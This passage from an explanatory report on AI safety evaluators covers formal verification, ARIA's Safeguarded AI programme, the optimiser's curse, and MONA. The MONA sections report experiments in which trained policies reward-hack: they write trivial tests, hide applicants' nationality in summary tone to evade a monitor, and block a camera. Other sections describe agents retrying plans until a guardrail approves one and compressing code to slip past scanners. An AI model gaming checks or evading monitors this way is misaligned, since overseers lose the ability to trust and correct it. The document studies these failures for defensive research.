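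The 2026 paper does restrict causal models to those that respect the order of events. Its dataset would also contain medical studies and other experiments, which record what happened when somebody intervened. These measures answer the criticism better for common actions than for new ones. The training data may describe thousands of people updating graphics drivers, but an agent may find a way to free disk space that nobody has tried.

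A commenter on LessWrong's page for the 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, objects that a powerful generator of hypotheses is likely to form hypotheses about itself. The commenter thinks any mismatch between its model and reality could then produce the equivalent of persistent goals, even without hidden goals. The 2026 design assumes that the predictor will model itself and is meant to ensure that training never rewards the effects. Its definition of a dangerous predictor also covers accidental steering. However, the argument for a small R is weakest for errors with a common cause, and a systematic mismatch is one of these.

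### Tests so far

Bengio and colleagues suggest testing a real system by comparing its answers to "x is true" with its answers to "this author would say x". They also suggest checking that answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation, and that the predictor doesn't endorse contradictory statements. As an early experiment, they propose fine-tuning an existing language model on rewritten data. The safety argument wouldn't cover such a model, but comparing it with an ordinarily trained one could show whether the method improves honesty. Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is evaluating each component at increasing scales.

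*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests existing language models as Bayesian reasoners. It looks for probabilities so inconsistent that a bettor could exploit them, measures how far a model's beliefs are from the exact posterior, and checks whether the gap leads to worse choices of experiment. Researchers could apply the same measurements to a prototype of the predictor in small worlds where they can calculate the right answer. The measurements wouldn't test consequence invariance or show how the predictor interprets "the diamond is there" when the camera shows a false image.

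In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the method requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. Both changes are large. The new objective needs a workable approximation to a posterior over everything people can state in words, and the data processing needs a rewriting program that doesn't exist yet. The predictor also has to be very capable. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that, at the launch of LawZero, Bengio said a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He also said he hoped to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at full scale. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed C$300 million to help pay for researchers and computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives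 $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

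## Formal world models and safety proofs

The Scientist AI guardrail relies on a trained predictor's estimate of risk. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio co-wrote, proposes replacing such estimates with mathematical proof wherever possible. It describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification within the world model, and gives the result in a form that others can audit.

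The world model is the predictor, since it has to determine what would happen if the AI system produced a given output. The specification serves as the judge, but people set it in advance, usually as a limit on the probability of harm. The evaluators described so far have no verifier. They forecast one or a few futures for a given plan, whereas a verifier has to cover every situation the world model allows.

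Dalrymple and colleagues want this because testing covers only the situations that testers try. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That inference no longer holds if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

### Degrees of rigour

Each part can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

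| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, checked against models people have made | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for a few simple properties | Tests that fill a template at random |
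| 4 | Models proven consistent with the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks defining some of the terms | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for safety in general | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
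| 7 | | Everything people want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

SafePred's language-model predictor would be a Level 1 world model, its policy rules would be a Level 2 specification, and the benchmarks its developers ran would be Level 2 verification. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above. A high level in one column doesn't make up for a low level in another, because a Level 10 proof about a Level 1 simulator shows only that a plan is safe in the simulator.

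One system can also mix levels. An engineer might describe a transformer with well-tested physics and its customers much more loosely.

### A controller for a power grid

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding plan of a British research programme, lists balancing an electricity grid as a possible early demonstration. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and a large enough mismatch causes a blackout. Suppose a neural network decides when to charge and discharge the grid's batteries. The world model would describe the power stations, lines, batteries and customers, and how the state of the grid changes from minute to minute.

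Dalrymple's example of a specification limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. For the grid, this could be

P(blackout with the controller, and no blackout if it did nothing) ≤ 0.05%

Doing nothing means leaving the batteries on their usual schedule. The one-day probabilities below are invented and far too high for a real grid.

| What happens | Probability | Blackout if the controller does nothing? | Blackout if it acts? |
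|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | 99.00% | No | No |
| Demand jumps faster than the schedule allows for | 0.90% | Yes | No |
| A power station fails just after the controller empties the batteries | 0.02% | No | Yes |
| A storm cuts the main lines | 0.08% | Yes | Yes |

The controller cuts the total chance of a blackout from 0.98% to 0.10%. Only the 0.02% in the third row counts against it, because full batteries would have covered the failed power station in that case. This is low enough to meet the specification.

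A specification that compared the two totals would be more lenient. A controller that prevented blackouts on 0.9% of days and caused them on 0.5% would lower the total, but 0.5% is ten times the 0.05% limit. A controller that never acts causes no blackouts, so it always meets the limit. The builder therefore needs a separate performance requirement, and Dalrymple's plan includes specifications of task success as well as safety.

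The verifier could establish the limit with a certificate, a piece of evidence that may be hard to find but is easy to check. Imagine a much simpler grid with n units of spare power. Each minute, it gains a unit with a probability of 90% and loses one with a probability of 10%, and a blackout occurs if n reaches 0. The certificate is a formula that gives each state a risk score:

score(n) = (1/9)ⁿ

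The score is 1 in a blackout. From any other state, the average score a minute later is the same as the score now:

0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ⁺¹ + 0.1 × (1/9)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1/9)ⁿ

If a score is never negative and never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. A grid that starts with four spare units has a score of 1/6,561, so its chance of a blackout is at most about 0.015%. The controller causes only some blackouts, so the probability that it causes one is also below 0.05%. This example assumes the grid can store unlimited power. Bad luck would eventually exhaust a real grid's limited storage, so a real certificate would cover a fixed period, such as a day.

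Anyone can check the two facts about the score without knowing who found the formula or how. On a real grid, nobody could write the formula by hand. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis that replaced Dalrymple's plan, Ammann suggests training neural networks to act as certificates. An AI system does the difficult search and a small, trusted program checks the result, so people don't have to trust the AI system.

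The program also has to check the 90%. In the simple grid this number is given, but in a real grid it depends on the neural network that runs the batteries, and the verifier must show that the network performs well enough in every state. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that this is hopeless for large AI models, because even one with a few billion parameters is far too big for existing tools. Verification can avoid the problem by checking each output instead of the whole network. Dalrymple's plan includes fast verifiers that run alongside the controller. They would work like a predictive guardrail, but with a proof instead of an estimate. The plan also proposes training smaller, specialised networks that would be easier to verify.

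### A proof covers the model

The proof applies to the model, so it guarantees power only if the real grid behaves as the model does. This is the central objection in Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Engineers used formal verification to show that the software landing the Perseverance rover on Mars had no internal bugs that would make it fail. The proof didn't cover the landing, or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would only reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

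Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proven to meet the specification for n steps will meet it in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the grid model has a 0.01% chance of being wrong each minute, the formula guarantees only 87% over the 1,440 minutes in a day. This is pessimistic, because many errors would be harmless. But to keep the allowance for model error down to 0.05% a day, ε would have to be about one in three million. Showing this with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about 16 years without an error, on a grid that never changed. The 0.015% from the proof would then be a small part of the total uncertainty. Hatfield-Dodds reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic, arguing that the framework shifts the problem to showing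 that the world model matches reality, and that researchers might do better to study the threats directly.

This is the same gap between forecast and reality as in the SmartVault example. Suppose the world model treats the reading on a frequency meter as the frequency of the grid. If someone tampers with the meter, the proof remains valid but the blackout still happens.

Formal models have one advantage over language-model predictors here. People can give the true frequency and the meter reading separate variables, allow the meter to fail, and write the specification in terms of the true frequency. Hibbard wanted utility functions defined on latent states to do the same. This approach needs no reporter, because people have already chosen what the variables mean. However, it protects only against the kinds of tampering that the model includes. The advantage also shrinks at Level 4 of the specification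 scale, where neural networks define terms such as "harm". If such a network is trained on people's labels, it could be another human simulator.

Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. One proposed application of the framework is a machine that makes DNA only if the sequence has a provably low risk of harm. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a whole body would also require detailed measurements of it as a starting point.

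Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models. But a dangerous system could have an accurate model that nobody else can read, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability and accuracy may conflict when a model has to cover human behaviour.

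### Sets of models

A more practical reply is that the model doesn't have to be exact. Ammann writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that it only has to be a "sound overapproximation", one that includes everything that could really happen, along with some things that couldn't. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without giving the exact value. Such a model also needs less data about starting conditions, because it can allow for every starting state within a range.

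Unlike a probabilistic forecast, which might give demand an average and a spread, a nondeterministic model gives a range without specifying which values are likelier. The verifier therefore has to prove that the specification holds for every value in the range.

In the simple grid, suppose engineers know only that the chance of gaining a unit each minute is between 80% and 95%, and that it may change with the weather. The certificate then has to hold in the worst case, so the score becomes (1/4)ⁿ. The average score stays level when the chance is 80% and falls when it is higher. Starting with four spare units now guarantees only that the chance of a blackout is at most 0.39%, which isn't good enough. Starting with six lowers that limit to 0.024%. The engineers can therefore still prove the grid is safe without knowing the exact chance of gaining a unit, but they have to keep 50% more power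 in reserve.

Ammann's answer on viruses works the same way. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, a model could check every protein the virus makes against every protein on the surface of human cells, and ban the sequence if any pair might let the virus in. The model wouldn't have to predict the course of an illness. This check would also ban some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admits that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

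Critics doubt that such sets can be both safe and useful. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that informative overapproximations are feasible. Another commenter asks how anyone could build one for human psychology. A set containing every way a person might react to a chatbot's message would include some terrible reactions, so a verifier would have to reject nearly every message. Ammann largely accepts this limit and doesn't recommend the approach for making chatbots safe. It suits domains that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

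Many of an office agent's actions fall between these cases. Engineers know how a file system works, so they could plausibly prove that an agent's command won't change a protected folder. But whether logs the agent deletes will matter to an auditor next year depends on people and institutions, and a range of predicted outcomes wide enough to be safe might rule out deleting anything.

### Checking the model as the system runs

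A run-time monitor compares incoming observations with what the model allows. If the grid's frequency falls faster than the model allows, the model is wrong in a way that may matter, and the monitor hands control to a simpler, more cautious backup. Because stopping isn't always safe, Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trustworthy backup suited to the task.

A backup also makes the proof easier. In a black-box simplex architecture, the verifier only has to prove that the backup could still recover, not that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely. Suppose the backup can recover the simple grid from three or more spare units, and the advanced controller can lose at most one unit a minute. With four units left, two more minutes could take the grid down to two, so the system lets the controller run for one more minute and then switches to the backup. Each check covers only two minutes,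 which helps answer Dickson's complaint that guarantees will hold only for short periods.

The safety guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and monitoring tests whether it is. A commenter on Ammann's post argues that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This is a fair criticism only of the name "guaranteed safe AI", which can suggest more than the framework provides.

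The more serious weakness is that a monitor has access only to observations. It can catch a model that underestimates demand, because the readings will drift out of range, but it can't catch tampering that keeps every reading within range. Dalrymple and colleagues propose verified sensors that erase their private cryptographic keys if someone interferes with them. A reading signed with such a key would show that the sensor sent it and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the camera was pointing at the diamond rather than at a photograph of one.

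Dickson raises the related problem that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests linking proofs to machines cryptographically, but this again requires hardware that nobody has tampered with.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build the framework through a programme it backs with £59 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple's 2024 plan centred on a "gatekeeper", a specialised AI system that would work out the consequences of another AI agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. The plan was to build it using frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. Some would help experts write the world model and specification, some would search for proofs, and one would become a controller that other systems could verify.

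Dalrymple hoped to demonstrate the gatekeeper in at least one area, such as the electricity grid, where full use could be worth billions of pounds. The larger aim was a political agreement among companies and countries to use only advanced AI with quantitative guarantees. They might rationally agree to this if they believed that such AI could protect against rogue AI within 15 years and earn more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way.

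In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped the selection of a team for the machine-learning part of the programme. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that recent models had repeatedly exceeded expectations. Many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive without it, and Dalrymple thought ARIA would probably not have chosen any team.

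In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann, as programme director, reports that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tooling because AI had progressed unexpectedly fast. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is now less likely, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient. Of the three original areas, scaffolding became "Tooling", machine learning disappeared, and applications now include projects that are only about computer security.

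The tooling is an open-source system in which many AI agents can write models, specifications and proofs, while a checker accepts only valid ones. Ammann expects people's work to shift towards auditing specifications and assumptions, because the proofs can't check those. The programme is due to end in late 2027 and is still funding a team that works on pharmaceutical supply chains.

The change of direction is little evidence about whether a gatekeeper would work, because ARIA cancelled the work on the gatekeeper's AI components before choosing anyone to do it. The change does put the first applications in software, where the gap between model and world is smallest. A program is already a formal object, so a proof about its code needs fewer assumptions than a proof about a city's electricity supply. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect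 connections between sites such as power stations. HACMS, a US defence research programme, had already used verified software on a helicopter, and the verified parts withstood sustained attacks by testers.

The remaining gap is mostly hardware, and attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of their chips. Someone building an evaluator for office agents could still use verified software now. An agent can't rewrite its activity log if a verified program controls the only way to write to it and the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. The judge would still depend on a forecast of what the log will contain, but the agent would have one less way to falsify it.

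## Searching for plans that score well

A proof about a world model covers every plan the model allows, so an agent can't get around it by trying more plans. A forecast doesn't give this protection, so an evaluator that is accurate on ordinary plans can become unreliable when an agent uses it to pick the best of many. The highest-scoring plans include both good plans and plans the evaluator overrates.

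### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that in decision analysis, the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated, even when the estimates are right on average. In its simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option gets 0.85 less than estimated, on average. With 30 options, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the average shortfall is about twice the standard deviation.

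Real plans differ in value, so selecting the highest-scoring plan also tends to pick a better one. Suppose the plans' true values and the evaluator's errors are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A plan's score is its value plus its error, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest of 100 scores averages 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.5.

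To find what the winner is worth, the builder has to work out how much of its score is error:

expected value = score × σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σₑ²)

Here σᵥ and σₑ are the standard deviations of the true values and the errors. Both are 1, so half of the winner's score is true value, about 1.8, and the other half is error.

| Plans compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value of the best plan |
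|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Searching more plans still finds better ones in this example, but it also widens the gap between the top plan's score and its value. This gap matters when the agent has to decide whether to act at all. If carrying out any plan reduces its value by 2, the top-scoring plan out of 100 appears to gain 1.5 but actually loses about 0.2.

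The gap is smaller when one option is clearly best. With three options whose true values are 1 apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, and the decision maker picks the right option 73% of the time. With values 3 apart, the average disappointment is 0.07, and the decision maker picks the right option 98% of the time. The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of a simulation error in their original paper, which gave 0.22 for values 1 apart.

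Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards the average using the formula above. If every score is equally unreliable, shrinking corrects the winning plan's score but doesn't change which plan wins. It can change the winner when some forecasts are less reliable than others. Suppose a routine plan scores 2 with an error of 0.5, and an unusual plan scores 3 with an error of 2. The routine plan shrinks to 1.6 and the unusual one to 0.6, so the routine plan wins.

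To make this correction, the builder has to know how large the forecast errors are, which takes a record of past forecasts and their outcomes. Choosing a correction is also difficult. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared ways of estimating the value of the winning option in an experiment and found that none was best in every setting. Taking the winner's estimate at face value worked best when the options differed a lot, while cross-fitting, which uses separate parts of the data to choose the winner and to value it, worked best when they were similar.

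### Errors with heavier tails

The search above keeps helping because very large errors are as rare as very large true values. If large errors are much more common than large true values (a "heavier tail" in statistics), the benefit of searching can disappear.

Suppose the true values are the same as before, but the chance of an error larger than x is now 1/x². One plan in 100 is then overrated by more than 10, and one in 10,000 by more than 100. Among 10,000 plans, the largest error is typically about 120, and the next largest is often tens of points smaller. The best plan is worth only 3.9, too little to make up that difference. The plan with the largest error therefore almost always scores highest, and since errors are unrelated to true values, that plan is worth about as much as one picked at random. The true value of the highest-scoring plan averages about 0.3 with 100 plans and only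 0.03 with 10,000, so searching more plans leads to a worse choice.

If the true values of plans have a heavier tail than the evaluator's errors, the highest score usually belongs to an excellent plan. The builder therefore needs to know whether the evaluator's errors can be larger than the value of the best plans. Many office tasks have a limit on how well they can go, since one working backup can't be much better than another. Large errors are also easy to miss in testing. If one plan in 10,000 triggers a severe error, a test of 1,000 plans has about a 90% chance of missing it.

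The example also makes the favorable assumption that the evaluator's errors are unrelated to a plan's value. In the SmartVault thought experiment, tampering with the camera both earns the plan a high score and loses the diamond. When the evaluator overrates bad plans in particular, an agent that searches for high scores can do worse than one that picks plans at random.

### Policies that exploit a model's errors

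In model-based reinforcement learning, a policy trains inside a learned world model instead of the real environment. This is cheaper and safer, but it also gives the policy many chances to exploit the model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

Suppose a warehouse robot's model learned from careful drivers and has no data on taking corners at full speed. It wrongly predicts that the load stays on. In simulated runs, fast cornering saves time and never drops anything, so training makes the policy do it more often. If the policy starts out doing this in one run out of 10,000, and each update doubles the odds, it will do it in most runs after 14 updates.

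A builder who measures the model's average accuracy on the old data will not notice the cornering error, because that data has almost no fast corners. Wang and colleagues argue similarly that in planning, the plans the search considers determine which parts of the model matter most. The usual remedy is to collect real data on what the policy now does and retrain the model. This fixes the error, but further training may lead the policy to another.

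A learned judge has the same weakness. Researchers need a true score to study it, so they often use the score from a large "gold" model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) follows this approach, which comes from a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues. The gold model labels pairs of answers, a smaller model learns to judge from those labels, and a policy trains against the smaller model. The researchers then score the policy with the gold model, which it has never trained against. Gao and colleagues found that the gold model's score rises and then falls as training continues, so training against a learned judge can improve a policy for a while before making it worse.

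### Blocking, choosing and training compared

The three uses of a factored evaluator put different amounts of pressure on its parts. The table runs from least to most.

| Use | Pressure on the predictor | Pressure on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a single action | Only errors that happen to affect this action matter | It scores one outcome that nobody selected for its approval |
| Choosing among plans | The most overrated plan tends to win | A lenient score can decide a close contest |
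| Training the policy | The policy learns which kinds of plan the predictor overrates and proposes more of them | The policy learns which outcomes the judge overrates and aims for them |

Blocking puts little optimization pressure on a guardrail only if the agent gets few attempts. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans, and the agent rewrites a harmful plan each time the guardrail refuses it. If the errors are independent, the chance of a harmful plan getting through is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. SafePred's feedback loop, which explains the problem and asks for another action, can make a guardrail more useful, but it also lets the agent search for a plan the guardrail will approve. A builder can limit retries or send repeated refusals to a person. If the builder also trains the policy to avoid refusals, the guardrail comes under the same optimization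 pressure as any other training signal.

Separating the judge from the predictor gives the judge some protection. If the judge reads only the forecast, the policy can influence it only through the outcomes the predictor describes. The predictor has to read the plan itself, so it faces most of the pressure from the policy's search for high-scoring plans. Consequence invariance doesn't remove this pressure, because it restricts how the predictor learns, not how hard a policy searches for the predictor's mistakes.

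### Turner's case against aiming at the evaluation

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that developers shouldn't build agents whose goal is to get a high score from an evaluator. Part of his argument appears in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, where an adversarial input is a plan that gets a high score by fooling the evaluator.

Turner illustrates the argument with a mother whose son is wasting his time at school. She could make him care either about doing things she would evaluate as hard work or about hard work itself. If he cares about her evaluation, he has a reason to look for ways to fool her, and he will find more of them the better he understands her. If he cares about hard work itself, he may still choose a bad way to study, but he has no reason to look for one.

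An AI system that searches for the plan its evaluator rates highest is like the boy who cares about his mother's evaluation. Asking it for diamonds makes little difference, because it still looks for a plan that gets a high rating for diamonds. Turner thinks making the evaluator smarter won't solve this, and estimated a 95% chance that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and a 90% chance even if the evaluator is reasonably smarter than the agent. The argument also applies to a reporter that answers honestly about the SmartVault on ordinary plans, because an agent that searches for a "yes" might find a plan for which the reporter is wrong.

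Turner objects only to some uses of scoring. People often think of a few plans and pick the one that feels best, but they aren't trying to find the plan that would produce the strongest feeling. Turner also distinguishes an agent that wants high scores from an agent whose builder used scores to train it, because the trained agent may want something else.

The main reply in the debate on LessWrong is that the alternative has the same problem at an earlier stage, because whoever instils the love of hard work may get it slightly wrong. The mother might end up with a boy who values difficult tasks and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades collapse. An AI trainer who mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones may reward the agent for making pictures. On this view, any method selects plans strongly for something, so a fair comparison depends on how wrong each target is likely to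 be. The same critic adds that an evaluator doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't exploit its remaining errors.

Turner replies that values can be somewhat wrong without leading to disaster, whereas one badly overrated plan is enough to ruin an exhaustive search. A supporter adds that the builder of an agent that aims at evaluations faces both problems, having to train the evaluator correctly and then defend it. The critic answers that two small problems may be better than one large one.

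A commenter on Turner's post suggests that a capable agent would avoid exhaustive search because it could predict that the search would return a plan that fools its evaluator. This depends on what the agent wants. If it accepts the judge's values and wants the real outcome to score well, as Hibbard's agents do, a wrong forecast is a problem for it too, so it has reason to make the predictor more accurate. But an agent that only wants a high number from the evaluator has no reason to object to a wrong forecast.

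The argument therefore applies most strongly to an agent that searches a huge space of plans against a fixed evaluator. It applies much less to a guardrail that checks plans from an agent with other aims. Training falls in between, because a policy can learn to exploit its evaluator without ever reasoning about it.

### MONA

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) reduces the pressure by changing what training rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed it at Google DeepMind to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy takes several steps that together earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, such as disabling a monitor so that it can cheat later.

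Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be:

ordinary credit = reward now + all later rewards

MONA credit = reward now + overseer's approval

Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones, but they still reinforce earlier steps that set up a hack. Under MONA, disabling a monitor earns credit only if the overseer thinks it's a good idea at the time. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the hack, as long as they have no reason to prefer that step.

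Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to control later states and rewards. The policy still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step, so MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks such as flattering a user. It also doesn't remove bad goals that a model gets from elsewhere.

### The three experiments

In the programming experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a coding problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. These invented scores illustrate the incentive to write correct but incomplete tests.

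| Tests | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Trivial | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because it credits them with the total reward, while MONA favours thorough ones because it credits them only with their own score. In the experiment, the policy with ordinary training learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, followed by code that always returned that answer. The MONA policy earned less reward during training but wrote better code, as measured by a separate set of high-quality tests.

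Filan (2025) questioned this result in an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. If trivial and thorough tests had received the same score, MONA would not have favored either, and the outcome would have depended on which kind the model already tended to write. Lindner agreed that the scoring model probably somewhat favored thorough tests, and said the team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He thinks such a preference is realistic, since a human overseer would also find trivial tests odd. A code-length penalty also helped, because it discouraged the policy from writing out the answer to each test in a single step.

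The loan experiment was about hidden reasoning. The policy rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

The policy with ordinary training learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. Given a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it described a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the same applicant was listed as English, it wrote that the figures left "very little disposable income". Its decisions became much less accurate when the researchers changed only the nationality, which shows that it was using the hidden signal. The MONA policy's decisions stayed the same, and it did about as well as anyone could without knowing the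 nationality.

The monitor probably had less to do with this than it seems. Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign in one run, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the policy still hid the information. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

The camera experiment is a small version of the SmartVault. In a grid game, the policy earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera watches the hole and ends the game after the first box. If the policy first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can get two boxes into the hole. Pushing in one box in ten steps would earn about 0.9, while blocking the camera and pushing in two in 30 steps would earn about 1.7.

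The researchers took the approval from a policy that already played as intended, so the approval measured how useful each position was for delivering one box. The MONA policy delivered one box and left the camera alone. When training looked further ahead, the policy began to block the camera. When the approval was less accurate, training had to look further ahead for the policy to complete the task, but even with very noisy approval the researchers could find a setting that worked without any hacking.

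### Approval based on outcomes

MONA stops working if the approval depends too much on results. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The policy learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality, so the hack returned.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of forming the approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

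| How the overseer forms its approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally from this point | It rejects plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | It rejects good plans that the overseer can't follow |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
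| Finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can steer the overseer into completing the hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator returns |
| Lets the agent finish in the real world | This is the same as ordinary training |

This is a problem for factored evaluators, because a strong predictor combined with a judge who scores only the result falls in the third row. In the loan example, the predictor could correctly forecast good decisions because it had noticed the hidden signal. The judge would approve them, and the policy would learn to hide nationality. Filan describes a dangerous middle level of understanding, where the overseer foresees the high reward without understanding its cause. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to approve the hack, and one who understands its cause will reject it. A forecast that describes how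 a result would come about is therefore safer than one that gives only the result.

An overseer can also imagine the wrong outcome. Filan recounts Richard Ngo's 2020 objection, in which an AI system writes a book and the overseer approves its opening paragraph. The overseer imagines a finished book that sells well, but doesn't notice that it would be propaganda in favour of AI. Lindner accepted that such a strategy could earn the most approval but thought training was unlikely to find it, because the early steps would have to look good for other reasons. Filan replied with a hypothetical AI chemist whose product makes the overseer slightly woozy and more generous. Each small increase in the effect would earn a little more approval, so training could gradually reach a harmful product. Lindner couldn't say why this wouldn't work.

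MONA also conflicts with RLHS, the method that shows evaluators simulated outcomes before they rate a chatbot's advice. Farquhar and colleagues point out that RLHS addresses flattery, which takes one step, while they are concerned with hacks that take several. Each method protects against a mistake that the other allows. Simulated outcomes suit advice on purchases such as a television, where the chatbot can't affect the simulator, while advance approval suits long tasks where early steps can corrupt later evidence.

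### The cost, and a later attempt

MONA policies earn less of the reward they train on, almost by definition. In the programming experiment this was an advantage, because the reward was flawed. When the reward is right, MONA can miss excellent plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, so training on their approval would have discouraged it.

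Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the loss in performance may be smaller than this suggests. Lee took the move seriously when he saw it, and people can often understand a surprising opening move by looking about ten moves ahead. Filan suggested measuring the loss by training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur and checking how far it surpasses that amateur. Lindner expects that people can guide agents more capable than they are, because recognising a good research proposal is easier than writing one.

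In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on existing systems, except perhaps where developers couldn't tolerate even rare hidden failures. They recommended better monitoring first, but warned against training a policy on the monitor's output with ordinary reinforcement learning. If a scanner penalises malicious code, for example, the policy may learn to compress the code so the scanner misses it. MONA gives the policy no reason to do this, because compressing the code wouldn't look useful to the overseer.

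The approval in the camera experiment came from an ideal source, which Heath (2026) tried replacing with a learned one in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In data released by the original team, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of games and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA produced 0% and 99.9%. Heath's learned reward was the difference between the estimates of two simple classifiers, one for the chance of intended behaviour and the other for the chance of hacking. The best run had no hacking, but the policy behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

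This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. Heath acknowledges that a policy that usually fails at the task has few chances to hack it. A longer run might produce a useful policy or bring the hacking back.

### Several models and a smaller search

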